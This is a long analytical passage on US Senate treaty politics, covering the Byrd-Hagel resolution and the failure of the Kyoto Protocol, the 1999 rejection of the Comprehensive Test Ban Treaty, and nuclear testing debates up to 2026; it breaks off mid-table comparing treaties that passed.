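The senators also wanted any agreement that needed their consent to come with an explanation of the laws and regulations it would require and an analysis of its costs.

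A sense-of-the-Senate resolution only states an opinion. It could not stop Clinton from signing a treaty or oblige senators who voted for it to vote the same way later. But 65 senators, about twenty of them Democrats, had sponsored this one, nearly twice the 34 needed to block a treaty.

The senators voted unanimously but disagreed widely, as the debate in the Congressional Record (1997) shows. Hagel argued that scientists had not established that there was a problem. Byrd believed that human activity was probably warming the climate and wanted a global programme to deal with it. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would vote for the resolution and then oppose the treaty regardless. Jon Kyl of Arizona thought the conditions too weak, because a developing country could accept the timetable with limits so loose that they changed nothing. John Kerry of Massachusetts wanted a treaty, treated the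 resolution as a question of negotiating tactics, and intended to vote for it.

Senators who wanted a treaty also used the debate to establish what the condition on developing countries meant. Byrd told them that each country's limits should suit its level of industrialization and could be modest at first, but had to be binding and begin in the same compliance period. Kerry read the condition more loosely and thought that a country without the money or technology might need several extra years. Hagel opposed emissions trading in any form, while Byrd thought that American negotiators might explore it.

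The vote therefore showed which treaties would fail, but not that any would pass. A treaty that met both conditions would still have lost Inhofe's vote, probably Kyl's and perhaps Hagel's, and nobody counted how many other senators would have opposed it. The Senate's win-set was smaller than the set of treaties that met the conditions, and it may have been empty.

### The cost estimates and the exemption of China and India

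The opponents' economic case relied on estimates of what it would cost to return American emissions to roughly their 1990 level. Senators cited several in the debate or placed them in the Congressional Record:

| Origin of the estimate | Cited by | Assumed policy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles River Associates, a modelling firm | Hagel | Emissions held at 1990 levels | Economic growth lower by 1 percent a year, and by 3 percent in later years |
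| Charles River Associates | Jack Kemp, in a newspaper article | The administration's plans | National output lower by 3.3 percent, with a likely loss of 250,000 jobs |
| AFL-CIO, the trade union federation | Hagel | The proposed treaty | 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs |
| DRI/McGraw-Hill, a forecasting firm | Mitch McConnell | The proposed treaty | National output lower by 2 to 3 percent a year |
| Unnamed economists | Trent Lott | A tax holding emissions at 1990 levels | National output lower by $350 billion |
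| Unnamed "preliminary estimates" | Wendell Ford | The proposed treaty | Up to 600,000 jobs a year |

The negotiators had not yet agreed on any target, so each estimate depended on a guess about what the treaty would require. Hagel blamed the range of estimates on the administration, which had promised its own economic model for more than a year and abandoned it that month. But Hagel and Kemp cited very different losses from the same firm's work. An economy 3.3 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been has lost roughly a year's growth, while one that grows one percentage point more slowly every year is nearly a tenth smaller after ten years. The senators rarely made clear which they meant.

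They objected to the exemption on climate grounds as well as competitive ones. Byrd cited a forecast that China's coal consumption would rise by 111 percent between 1995 and 2015, against 22 percent for the United States. Frank Murkowski cited government projections that China's carbon emissions would overtake America's by 2015. Opponents argued that if only the industrial countries had limits, heavy industry would move elsewhere, and so would its emissions. Hagel quoted a draft report, commissioned by the Department of Energy, on six industries that included steel, cement and chemicals. It concluded that the main effect would be to shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. Byrd found a related government analysis worrying, but noted that it described a worst case.

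On cost, supporters of a treaty pointed to the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which Congress had set up in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Max Baucus of Montana said the market had cut emissions for less than a tenth of the cost industry had predicted. Kerry and Joseph Lieberman wanted a similar international market, so that firms could make reductions wherever they were cheapest. John Chafee of Rhode Island, who was also sympathetic to a treaty, pointed out that the comparison was difficult because there was no pollution-control technology for carbon dioxide.

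The administration eventually published an estimate in July 1998, when the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the United States could reach its Kyoto target at a "relatively modest cost" if it could use the treaty's trading provisions. An official told Downie, however, that the council had shared the Treasury's doubts about whether this was possible. The conclusion also depended on international markets that did not yet exist.

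Patty Murray of Washington defended the exemption, arguing that the industrial countries had emitted more per person and could better afford to act. Wirth compared the treaty to a rowing boat in which the United States would pull a heavier oar at first and everyone would pull together later. McConnell answered that such a boat would go round in circles. Developing countries argued that the rich countries should make all of the reductions. Kerry, Lieberman and Chafee wanted the large developing countries to accept binding limits too, and differed from Hagel mainly over how soon those limits should apply and how strict they should be.

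### From Kyoto to the rejection of 2001

Under the Berlin Mandate, American negotiators could not demand new commitments from developing countries, but they could not expect the Senate to approve a treaty without them. On October 22, 1997, Clinton announced that the United States would return its emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. This target was a compromise over the size of the American cut and did not address the exemption for developing countries.

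Six senators belonged to the monitoring group that joined the American delegation in Kyoto: Hagel, who chaired it, Kerry, Chafee, Lieberman, Baucus and Mike Enzi of Wyoming. Byrd reported on the outcome in a speech on January 29, 1998 (Congressional Record, 1998). The United States had agreed to cut its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level. The administration estimated the real cut at about 3 percent after allowing for some technical provisions, but had not published the analysis behind this estimate. Developing countries had refused binding commitments, and China's refusal had been unambiguous.

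Byrd praised the negotiators for securing emissions trading between industrial countries and a way for those countries to earn credits by paying for reductions in developing ones. But he concluded that the protocol met neither of the Senate's conditions. It plainly failed the one on developing countries, and without a proper analysis nobody could rule out serious economic harm. He said there was "virtually no chance" of winning two thirds of the Senate, and that the president had indicated that he agreed.

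The administration then tried to get the missing commitments one country at a time. At a conference in Buenos Aires in November 1998, President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would accept a target, and the United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. Kazakhstan made a similar offer. Talks with China had no immediate success, according to Hovi and colleagues. Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress attached an amendment to a spending bill to stop the government from using its funds for Kyoto-related initiatives.

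Clinton never submitted the protocol. Talks on its detailed rules collapsed in The Hague in November 2000, after a dispute between the United States and the European Union. George W. Bush had opposed Kyoto during the presidential campaign but had promised legislation on carbon dioxide at home. In March 2001 he rejected the protocol and dropped the domestic promise. His objections followed the Senate's two conditions. He said the protocol exempted 80 percent of the world and would seriously harm the economy, and he cited the 95 to 0 vote as proof of a consensus against it. The protocol later entered into force without the United States.

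### Why a government signed what it could not ratify

To find out why this happened, Hovi and colleagues interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans who had taken part in the climate negotiations or observed them closely, including members of the Kyoto delegations and former White House officials. The interviewers first asked why the United States had not joined, without revealing their own ideas, then read out three possible explanations and asked for comments. Each explanation drops one assumption of the two-level model.

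| Explanation | Assumption it drops | Support among the interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Other governments thought the Senate was bluffing, and the White House thought it could win senators over later | Negotiators know what each country can ratify | Considerable; the Norwegians' preferred explanation |
| European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it | Governments judge the treaty only on its immediate merits | Much the weakest; notable only among the Germans |
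| Clinton and Gore had given up on the Senate and wanted to look climate-friendly | Leaders have no policy preferences of their own | The most overall, especially among Germans and Americans, but also the harshest criticism |

Several Europeans recalled that their delegations had not understood the American system. One German said most of them believed a determined president could override the Senate. Another said parliaments pass resolutions all the time and governments ignore them. They also had some reason to suspect a bluff. Byrd said in 2003 that he had meant the resolution to strengthen the negotiators' position, which is the tactic the Schelling conjecture describes.

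The resolution seems to have helped the Americans up to a point. A German participant thought they had used it to press for flexibility on emissions trading and on carbon "sinks", such as forests. But it could not get them the concession the senators cared about most, limits on developing countries' emissions, because the Europeans could not grant it. Only China, India and the other developing countries could accept those limits, and the Berlin Mandate gave them strong grounds to refuse.

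Other interviewees doubted that anyone could have misread a unanimous vote. Hovi and colleagues write that at least 67 senators would have had to change their minds. The number would have been 62 if all five who did not vote had favoured the treaty, but that would have been almost as hard to achieve.

Some believed that Europe was willing to go on without the United States, because German ministers faced pressure at home to return with ambitious targets. Interviewees countered that the Europeans had conceded a lot to keep the United States in, and that people were very surprised when the European Union later rescued the treaty. Two of them thought environmentalists had adopted the idea that Europe would go on alone mainly after 2001, to make the best of Bush's decision.

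The dispute about Clinton and Gore was sharper. Several interviewees said the American delegation held out for the 1990 level until Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to be more flexible. A German participant said the Europeans concluded they could get a deal on their own terms. An American said the administration had no strategy for the Senate, where it would have needed champions, and no way to quiet the industries that stood to lose. Gore's defenders replied that his concern about the climate was long-standing and genuine. They added that a White House task force worked to win over industry and the public after Kyoto, and that the administration was still looking for a version of the protocol the Senate might accept when the talks in The Hague collapsed.

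If Clinton had wanted to blame the Republicans, he could have sent the treaty to the Senate and let them vote it down. One German suggested that the Monica Lewinsky scandal had made it hard for him to approach the Senate at all. A vote would also have been awkward for Democrats who had supported the Byrd-Hagel resolution, because they would have had to oppose their president or reverse themselves.

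Much of this quarrel is about why Clinton signed. One American who defended him said that he signed because he thought it was right, but had no intention of submitting the treaty to the Senate. A more critical American said that officials hoped an existing treaty would make a later agreement with the Senate easier. In both accounts, Clinton signed without expecting a vote while he was in office. Signing carried little political risk for him and left the problem of ratification to a successor, who might have been Gore. If these accounts are right, the other governments were relying on a promise that the administration did not expect to carry out soon.

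The interviews cannot settle the matter. Most took place in 2008, when the outcome was already known and Gore had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Some of the American interviewees were describing their own administration's decisions, and no interviewees came from developing countries. Hovi and colleagues report the balance of opinion without counting how many interviewees supported each explanation.

### Whether the Senate's vote caused the failure

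Clinton's officials told Downie that the White House had signalled to Democratic senators that they could vote for the resolution, because letting it pass seemed better than a fight. In hindsight, many of them considered this a serious mistake. The unanimity that Bush cited in 2001 was therefore partly a result of the Clinton White House's signal.

A fight would probably not have saved the treaty, though. Even if all 35 senators who had not sponsored the resolution would have approved a treaty that exempted developing countries, the president would still have needed 32 of the sponsors to reverse themselves. Opposition also predated the vote. Congress had killed the energy tax in 1993, legislators had warned against the exemption before the Berlin meeting, and senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farming states had reasons to fear limits on carbon regardless of the resolution.

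Both conditions also had supporters in the executive branch. The Department of Energy had wanted commitments from developing countries in 1995. The State Department had called it critical to include these countries in the next steps, as the Senate noted in the resolution's preamble, but the department proposed to discuss limits for them only after Kyoto. Baucus told the Senate that Wirth had described the resolution as "largely on the button" and had agreed with its thrust on developing countries. The White House and the Senate therefore disagreed more about timing than about the aim, and the administration had already accepted a sequence in Berlin that it could not change alone.

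The Treasury's view of costs was closer to the Senate's than to the EPA's. After Wirth committed the United States to binding limits, the National Economic Council persuaded the White House to let it co-chair the agencies' climate discussions, which an environmental office had led until then. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and his deputy, Lawrence Summers, argued against the policy inside the White House. Clinton overruled them in October 1997, but Downie found that by the time of the Hague talks the economic agencies had become a strong check on the EPA. Gore was by then running for president, and many of his advisers thought climate change would lose him votes in industrial swing states.

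Downie attributes these changes largely to the stage of the negotiations. An agency, like an interest group, takes notice when it can see how an agreement will burden it. In 1995 there was no numerical target to object to, so the officials who would later resist the treaty let through the decision that most shaped it. His evidence is mostly the recollections of unnamed officials, which he checked against one another and against documents.

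If he is right, the Berlin Mandate of April 1995 hurt the treaty's chances in the Senate more than the Senate's vote in July 1997 did. The vote made it harder for the senators who took part to change sides, and it led American diplomats to seek promises from Argentina and Kazakhstan. But it mostly recorded opposition that any treaty written under the Berlin Mandate would have met.

### What an observer could have seen in July 1997

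A careful newspaper reader could have forecast in July 1997 that the Senate would not approve the treaty then under negotiation. The Senate's resolution insisted on new commitments from developing countries, which the Berlin Mandate ruled out. Reopening the mandate would have required the agreement of the countries that benefited from it, and Byrd had already told the Senate that China steadfastly refused any binding obligation. The State Department was not planning to meet the Senate's condition at Kyoto either.

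The names behind the 95 to 0 vote were more informative than the total. Inhofe would have opposed any version of the treaty, so his vote was no surprise. But any coalition of 67 would have had to start with senators who wanted a treaty, such as Kerry, Lieberman and Chafee, and they agreed with the opponents that developing countries had to take part. Byrd accepted that the climate was changing and still said he would join in "the assassination of the treaty" if it exempted those countries.

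Kibris's model gives a reason to discount such statements. But even if half of the 65 sponsors had been bluffing, the rest would have been at most two votes short of the 34 needed to block the treaty. The administration had also just abandoned its own economic model, so it could not show that the treaty met the senators' condition about serious harm.

Clinton's signature was much harder to forecast. The Senate's resolution was about signing, and anyone who assumed that presidents do not sign what they cannot ratify would have expected the United States to refuse the text in Kyoto or leave it unsigned. The signature then misled people into expecting ratification. Several world leaders expressed shock when Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, although the Senate had given no sign of changing its position since the vote.

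## Taking a treaty to the vote: the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

Clinton did not submit the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, which would have rejected it. He did submit the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which he had signed on September 24, 1996, but the Senate took no action on it for two years. Then, in less than two weeks in October 1999, senators scheduled a vote, held a short debate and defeated the treaty. The Senate had not rejected a security treaty since Versailles. The day before the vote, 62 of the 100 senators asked their leaders to postpone it.

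The treaty bans nuclear explosions. To detect violations, it provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and inspections at the sites of suspicious events. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it.

### Two years in committee

Clinton submitted the treaty to the Senate with a letter dated September 22, 1997 (U.S. Senate, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1997). The next day it went to the Committee on Foreign Relations, chaired by Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina. In January 1998 Helms wrote to Clinton that he would hold no hearings on the test ban until the administration had submitted the Kyoto Protocol, which had no chance in the Senate, and a set of changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, an agreement with Moscow that restricted missile defences.

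The administration planned to submit the ABM changes once the Russian parliament had ratified START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, but the parliament did not act. American officials were therefore relying on a Russian vote to get the test ban treaty moving in Washington.

In *What Went Wrong*, the Arms Control Association's post-mortem on the vote, Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition that favoured the treaty, blames his own side for much of what followed. In early 1998 the administration collected endorsements from four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories and NATO members, but it then gave priority to the midterm elections and NATO enlargement. In the first half of 1999, Clinton's impeachment trial, the war over Kosovo and allegations of espionage at the weapons laboratories diverted attention from the treaty. Nobody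 in the administration had the job of winning votes for it. Many people on both sides also put off preparing because Helms's refusal led them to expect no debate.

### The public campaign and the private count

Senator Jon Kyl, who had thought the Senate's conditions for a climate treaty too weak, began organising against the test ban in the spring of 1999. He and a few colleagues asked like-minded Republicans how they would vote, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. Their staff wrote briefing books and arranged meetings, letters and phone calls from experts who opposed the treaty. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, briefed Republican senators. Several insiders thought he had persuaded many of them, including the majority leader, Trent Lott of Mississippi. Kyl later said he had 34 votes against the treaty, enough to block it, by September 14. By the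 end of the month he had 42 of the 55 Republican senators.

The treaty's supporters worked in public. On July 20 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings and a vote, and two Republicans, Arlen Specter and Jim Jeffords, wrote their own. Polls showed that 70 to 80 percent of Americans favoured the treaty. Kimball counted more than 120 newspaper editorials for it and fewer than 10 against. Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, was pressing hardest, and Helms replied to him by suggesting he write to the president to ask for the Kyoto Protocol.

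On September 8 Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until it took up the treaty. He wanted the United States to approve the treaty before the signatories met in Vienna in early October. Lott answered that the treaty could be defeated if supporters forced it to the floor too early.

### Lott's offer

On September 22, Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, met the Senate's Democratic leaders. They agreed to propose a non-binding resolution calling for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000. Someone said Lott might respond by calling a vote at short notice, but they thought this unlikely and went ahead.

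About a week later Lott offered a vote by October 7, with ten hours of debate. The Democrats bargained for a little more time and accepted on October 1. Under the agreement, described in the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the Senate would bypass the Foreign Relations Committee and vote as early as October 12, after 18 hours of debate. Each party's leadership could offer one amendment to the resolution of ratification. This was a unanimous consent agreement, which the Senate can adopt or change only if every senator accepts.

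The limit of one amendment a side mattered as much as the short timetable. Two years earlier the administration had won approval for a ban on chemical weapons by negotiating almost two dozen conditions with sceptical senators. Helms did not want that to happen again, and the limit prevented the administration from negotiating a similar set of conditions for the test ban.

Clinton's staff disliked the terms and eventually advised the Democrats to refuse them, but the Democratic leaders, Tom Daschle and Joseph Biden, had reasons to accept. They had demanded a vote all summer and would have looked foolish turning one down, and if they refused, the treaty would probably not come up again until 2001. Biden said that if the treaty was going to die, the public should at least see who was responsible. Many Democrats also expected to win at least a simple majority, which would give them an issue for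 the 2000 elections, and hoped that some Republicans would lose their nerve when they had to vote in public. The Democrats did not know about Kyl's count, although at least one Democratic aide later said they had suspected that Lott had the votes.

### The attempt to postpone

Clinton began campaigning for the treaty on October 4. At a White House dinner the next evening, senators from both parties told him he was going to lose. For the following week the administration lobbied senators to vote for the treaty while lobbying their leaders not to hold the vote.

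The hearings took place between October 5 and October 7, and the Foreign Relations Committee held one day of them. The White House spokesman pointed out that the committee had held 8 days of hearings on the ABM Treaty, 23 on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and 19 on START I.

Lott would delay the vote only if Clinton asked him to in writing and promised that the treaty would not come up again during his presidency. Clinton sent the request on October 11 but would not make the promise. Berger explained that the president did not want to tell the world that the United States was giving up on non-proliferation for an election year.

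Daschle then promised not to bring the treaty up before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed. But any senator could veto the postponement, and Kyl, Helms, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith told Lott that they would. Smith said on the Senate floor that there was "no conservative victory" in a postponement, because it would let the White House claim that it had saved the treaty.

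The Senate could still have avoided the vote without unanimous consent. To take up the treaty again, Lott had to move that the Senate return to its Executive Calendar, which required only a simple majority. Of the 62 senators who had signed the letter asking for a delay, 24 were Republicans. If five of them had joined the 45 Democrats, the motion would have failed. All 24 voted with Lott, and the motion passed 55 to 45. John Warner of Virginia, who had helped organize the letter, said that Republicans should never have to challenge their own leader.

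The vote on the resolution of ratification followed the same day, October 13.

| | For | Against | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans (54) | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Democrats (45) | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 51 | 1 |

The four Republicans in favour were Specter, Jeffords, John Chafee and Gordon Smith. The independent was Bob Smith. Robert Byrd, the Democrat who voted "present", thought the Senate had abdicated its duty by rushing. The treaty was 18 votes short of two thirds of the 99 senators who voted for or against it.

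### Could anyone detect a small explosion?

Both sides accepted that some nuclear explosions would be too small to detect, but they disagreed about whether a country could gain anything from them.

The United States reads the treaty as setting a "zero-yield" standard. No test may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, the process that makes a nuclear weapon explode, however little energy it releases. The standard permits subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out. The Hiroshima bomb's yield, the energy it released, was equal to that of about 15,000 tons of TNT. A hydronuclear test, which does produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, can have a yield so low that it is extremely hard to detect. The treaty does not define "explosion", and Russia and China may think that it allows hydronuclear tests.

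Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the Armed Services Committee that tests below 1,000 tons could be useful for some designs and that monitors would probably never be able to identify them as nuclear. He thought the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it kept strictly to zero yield while other countries tested up to the limit of detection.

The day before, the defence secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Henry Shelton, had told the same committee that tests small enough to escape detection were not militarily significant. Kimball, making the same argument, wrote that the treaty's stations, American intelligence and civilian earthquake monitors could together detect explosions of one ton or less, though the very smallest might go undetected. In a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon, a smaller nuclear explosion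 sets off a larger one, and Kimball argued that a test below a few hundred tons could not adequately show whether such a weapon would work. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had judged that the very smallest tests would contribute little to a new type of weapon.

If both of Kimball's figures are right, a country that cheated would be caught long before it learned anything useful. But *WSJ*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives a higher detection limit of about 500 tons for the international network alone. A country monitored only by that network might be able to hide tests of a few hundred tons, roughly the size at which Kimball thought tests began to be informative. It could improve its chances by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

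Clinton conceded that small tests were hard to detect but argued that the treaty would help detect them, since it gave the United States a right to ask for inspections and monitoring stations in places it could not otherwise reach. A country could test in secret with or without a treaty, but the United States would know less about it without one. Opponents answered that without a treaty the United States could test too.

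### Could the weapons last without tests?

The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. It maintains its warheads through a program it calls stockpile stewardship, which cost $4.5 billion a year in 1999. Every year technicians take apart a sample of warheads to look for deterioration, and they replace or rebuild parts as needed. Scientists also use computer simulations, laser experiments and subcritical tests to study how the weapons behave.

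Lott and Kyl argued that only nuclear tests would reveal some problems. They cited a 1987 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to deal with ageing or design faults. In three quarters of those cases, they said, only testing had revealed the problem. Kimball answered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories, which listed about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had discovered fewer than 1 percent of them, and all but one of those tests involved weapons that had entered service before 1970 and had since been retired.

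These figures are more compatible than the two sides implied, because Lott counted designs and Kimball counted individual defects. If testing had found only a few faults, but each affected a whole class of warheads, those faults would make up a large share of Lott's count and almost none of Kimball's. Kimball's point about the age of the weapons is stronger, because it suggests that testing had stopped finding faults in the kind of warhead the United States still had.

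Richard Garwin, a physicist who testified for the treaty, argued that the United States did not need new science to keep its arsenal working. He said engineers could rebuild a proven warhead to its original specifications any number of times, and it would be as good as new each time. On this view, the greater danger was that the laboratories would change the designs.

The laboratory directors were harder to interpret. In February 1998 they said that stewardship would let the United States keep its deterrent without testing. On October 7, 1999, they told senators that the country was heading into "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee success. Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore called the stewardship programme an excellent bet but not a sure thing. The next day the directors wrote jointly that they were confident in the programme, provided it had full and lasting funding. By then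 opponents were quoting the testimony in the debate.

Kimball suspected the directors of stressing the difficulties to protect their budgets. Others wondered whether the directors had sensed which side would win, or were simply scientists who would not call anything certain. Their statements are fairly consistent, though. They always thought the programme would probably work but never promised that it would, and senators had to decide whether that was enough. Schlesinger thought it was not, and testified that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without tests and that the full programme would not be running for another ten years.

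### A ban with no end date

Schlesinger especially criticized the ban's permanence. A senator might be willing to vouch for the next ten years of the warheads' reliability, the monitoring network and the government's judgement about which weapons it needed, but hesitate to vouch for the next fifty.

The administration answered that the country could leave the treaty. The resolution before the Senate included six safeguards that Clinton had first set out in 1995. Under the last of them, if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a type of warhead critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared to withdraw, citing the country's "supreme national interests", and resume testing. But a president who did this would be telling the world that he doubted America's nuclear weapons, and senators could reasonably wonder whether any president would do it in time.

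American negotiators had at one stage wanted terms that would have met some of these concerns, including a chance to leave after ten years, an allowance for some very small tests and easier rules for requesting inspections. The United States gave these up after other governments fiercely opposed them. After the vote, Brent Scowcroft, the first President Bush's national security adviser, and Arnold Kanter proposed a time limit and an allowance for low-yield tests. Kimball thought it naive to expect such changes, because 61 states had negotiated the text and 155 had signed it. In Putnam's terms, the changes that might have brought the treaty into the Senate's win-set would have taken it out of other countries' win-sets. Allowing small tests would also have let Russia and China carry them out.

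### Partisanship, security and the White House

Clinton called the vote "partisan politics of the worst kind". The roll call supports him, and so does the 55 to 45 vote that preceded it, in which even the four Republicans who favoured the treaty helped to bring about its defeat. Conservatives had attacked Lott for voting for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, and he had told Democrats that he would not expose himself to that again. But party loyalty explains the timing of the vote and the refusal to postpone it better than it explains the opposition to the treaty, since the same Republican majority had let the chemical weapons treaty through.

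Opponents said the treaty failed on its merits. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* cites as evidence the moderates who voted no, such as Richard Lugar of Indiana, who had consistently supported arms control agreements. *Arms Control to Suit a New World*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times that November, attributed the defeat to changes in strategy and arms control since the end of the Cold War. Six Republican former defence secretaries had warned that confidence in US nuclear weapons would decline without tests.

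Lugar's position only partly supports this view. He gave substantive reasons for voting no, but he also told the Senate that many members knew little about the treaty and that the schedule had squeezed months of work into a few days. By Kyl's count, more than a third of the Senate had decided before any witness testified. John McCain voted no but said he would have preferred to wait. A few days after the vote, Chuck Hagel, another Republican who had voted no, wrote with the Democrat Joseph Lieberman that most senators still hoped to find common ground on a test ban. Some Republicans apparently rejected this text on this schedule rather than any test ban, much as the ratifiers in Humphreys's model turn down an acceptable agreement in the hope of a better one.

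The third explanation is that the administration mishandled the treaty. Lott said afterwards that his side had been checking the votes and the White House had not. The Ashbrook Center compared Clinton unfavourably with Woodrow Wilson, who wore himself out touring the country for the Treaty of Versailles, but Wilson is an odd model because he lost too. Clinton's staff had deliberately avoided a public fight because they thought they could win Republican votes only by negotiating conditions quietly, as they had with the chemical weapons treaty. The plan made sense, but they did very little negotiating for two years. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright did not announce a task force to work with senators on their concerns until November 10, four weeks after the vote.

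By October 1 no campaign could have succeeded. Kyl's 42 pledges left only 13 other Republicans, and the treaty needed 22 even if every Democrat voted for it. It is less clear whether the treaty could have passed with an earlier start. Even if all 24 Republicans who asked for a delay had been open to persuasion, the administration would have needed at least 18 of them. Some of the 24 opposed the treaty outright and only wanted to spare the country the embarrassment of a public defeat. Better handling would probably have avoided the vote, but I'd want more evidence before concluding that it would have produced 67 votes for a permanent, zero-yield ban.

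### What a vote-counter could have seen

Kyl hid his count well, but much of the evidence was public.

| Date | What happened | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Helms tied hearings to the Kyoto Protocol and the ABM changes | Senators would have no regular occasion to raise their doubts and settle them |
| July 20, 1999 | All 45 Democrats asked for a vote, and two Republicans wrote a similar letter | Supporters still had to find 20 more Republicans |
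| September 9 | A lobby group sent Lott a letter against the treaty from 52 opponents | The opposition was organized and had its arguments ready |
| September 10 | Lott warned that a premature vote could defeat the treaty | The majority leader doubted that the votes were there |
| Late September | Lott offered the vote that Republicans had refused for two years | He had probably counted and expected to win |
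| October 1 | The agreement allowed each side one amendment | Nobody could win over doubters by negotiating conditions |

Lott's change of course was the most informative of these, since a majority leader who controls the schedule has little reason to allow a vote that he might lose. The Democrats could learn much less from the size of their own support, because the treaty's fate depended on Republicans. The polls didn't help either. Opponents judged that public support was shallow and that voters would soon forget the issue, and other issues did decide the 2000 election.

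Supporters knew they needed several influential Republicans who believed in international agreements, because undecided colleagues would follow their lead. By late September supporters had made little progress with any of these Republicans. Warner, Lugar, Hagel and Pete Domenici had all come out against the treaty by the end of the first day of debate.

### Testing policy after the vote

Hours after the defeat, Clinton announced that the United States would continue its moratorium on testing. Albright then wrote to foreign governments that the country would keep meeting its obligations as a signatory. Lott and Helms objected that the Senate's vote had released the United States from those obligations by making clear that it would not join the treaty. Kimball replied that this decision belongs to the president, and pointed out that Jimmy Carter had kept observing SALT II, an arms treaty that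 the Senate never approved.

When that Congress ended, the treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, where it can stay indefinitely, so a later president could ask for another vote without submitting it again. George W. Bush opposed ratification but kept the moratorium. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never pressed for a vote. Ambrose (2016) reported in *Senate Holds First Hearing on Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Since 1999* that the committee did not hold another hearing on the treaty until September 2016, and that hearing was about a proposed United Nations resolution.

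U.S. law no longer requires the moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) traces it to a 1992 act of Congress that banned American underground tests after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so, which lifted the ban. Each president since then has chosen to continue the moratorium as policy, including Donald Trump in his first term, although his officials discussed a test in 2020.

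This helps explain why rejecting the treaty seemed to senators to have little downside in 1999. Without the treaty, the United States was not testing, its rivals were not openly testing either, and the country was still free to start again. This remained the case for a quarter of a century.

### Statements on renewed testing since October 2025

On October 29, 2025, shortly before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) noted that this would be a massive shift in policy. In December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what, if anything, would change.

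The words "on an equal basis" seem to refer to the old dispute about very small nuclear explosions. Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of nuclear experiments above zero yield and raised concerns about China. Schneider (2025) defended the president on this point in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*. The Hoover Institution thinks later events confirm that the administration intends tests comparable to those it attributes to Russia and China. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, has said that suspected Chinese tests justify preparing to resume explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. Russia and China deny the accusations, and President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

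The reliability argument has weakened since 1999. The government has certified the stockpile every year since 1996. *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports that the government completed the latest certification on September 22, 2025, a few weeks before Trump's post. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that new tests would mainly help Russia and China, because the United States has carried out more tests (1,054 by its own count) and has better computers. If Trump did order a full underground test, the official target is to carry it out within 24 to 36 months.

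The detection argument has become more pressing because American officials now say that China carried out a decoupled, or muffled, explosion at its Lop Nur test site in 2020. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reported that the aim was to learn to recognize muffled explosions.

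American diplomats have been asking China for the kind of access that the treaty's supporters promised in 1999. According to Kommersant, they have proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments in confidential talks. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported on October 6 that the Trump administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but no country can request one until the treaty enters into force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and the administration has said that it will not seek the Senate's consent (Arms Control Association, 2025).

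## Winning the last votes: treaties that passed and what they cost

In 1963 the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, thirty-six years before it rejected the comprehensive test ban. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground explosions, and President John F. Kennedy promised doubtful senators a good deal of weapons work before they voted. Other presidents have won the required two-thirds majority in similar ways. The table compares five treaties that passed with SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which Jimmy Carter gave up on.

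| Treaty | Senate vote | Votes to spare | What the president offered or relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 80–19 (1963) | 14 | Continued underground testing and other safeguards |
| SALT II | None (set aside in 1980) | – | A larger defence budget |
| Montreal Protocol | 83–0 (1988) | 27 | Producers who preferred international limits to American ones |
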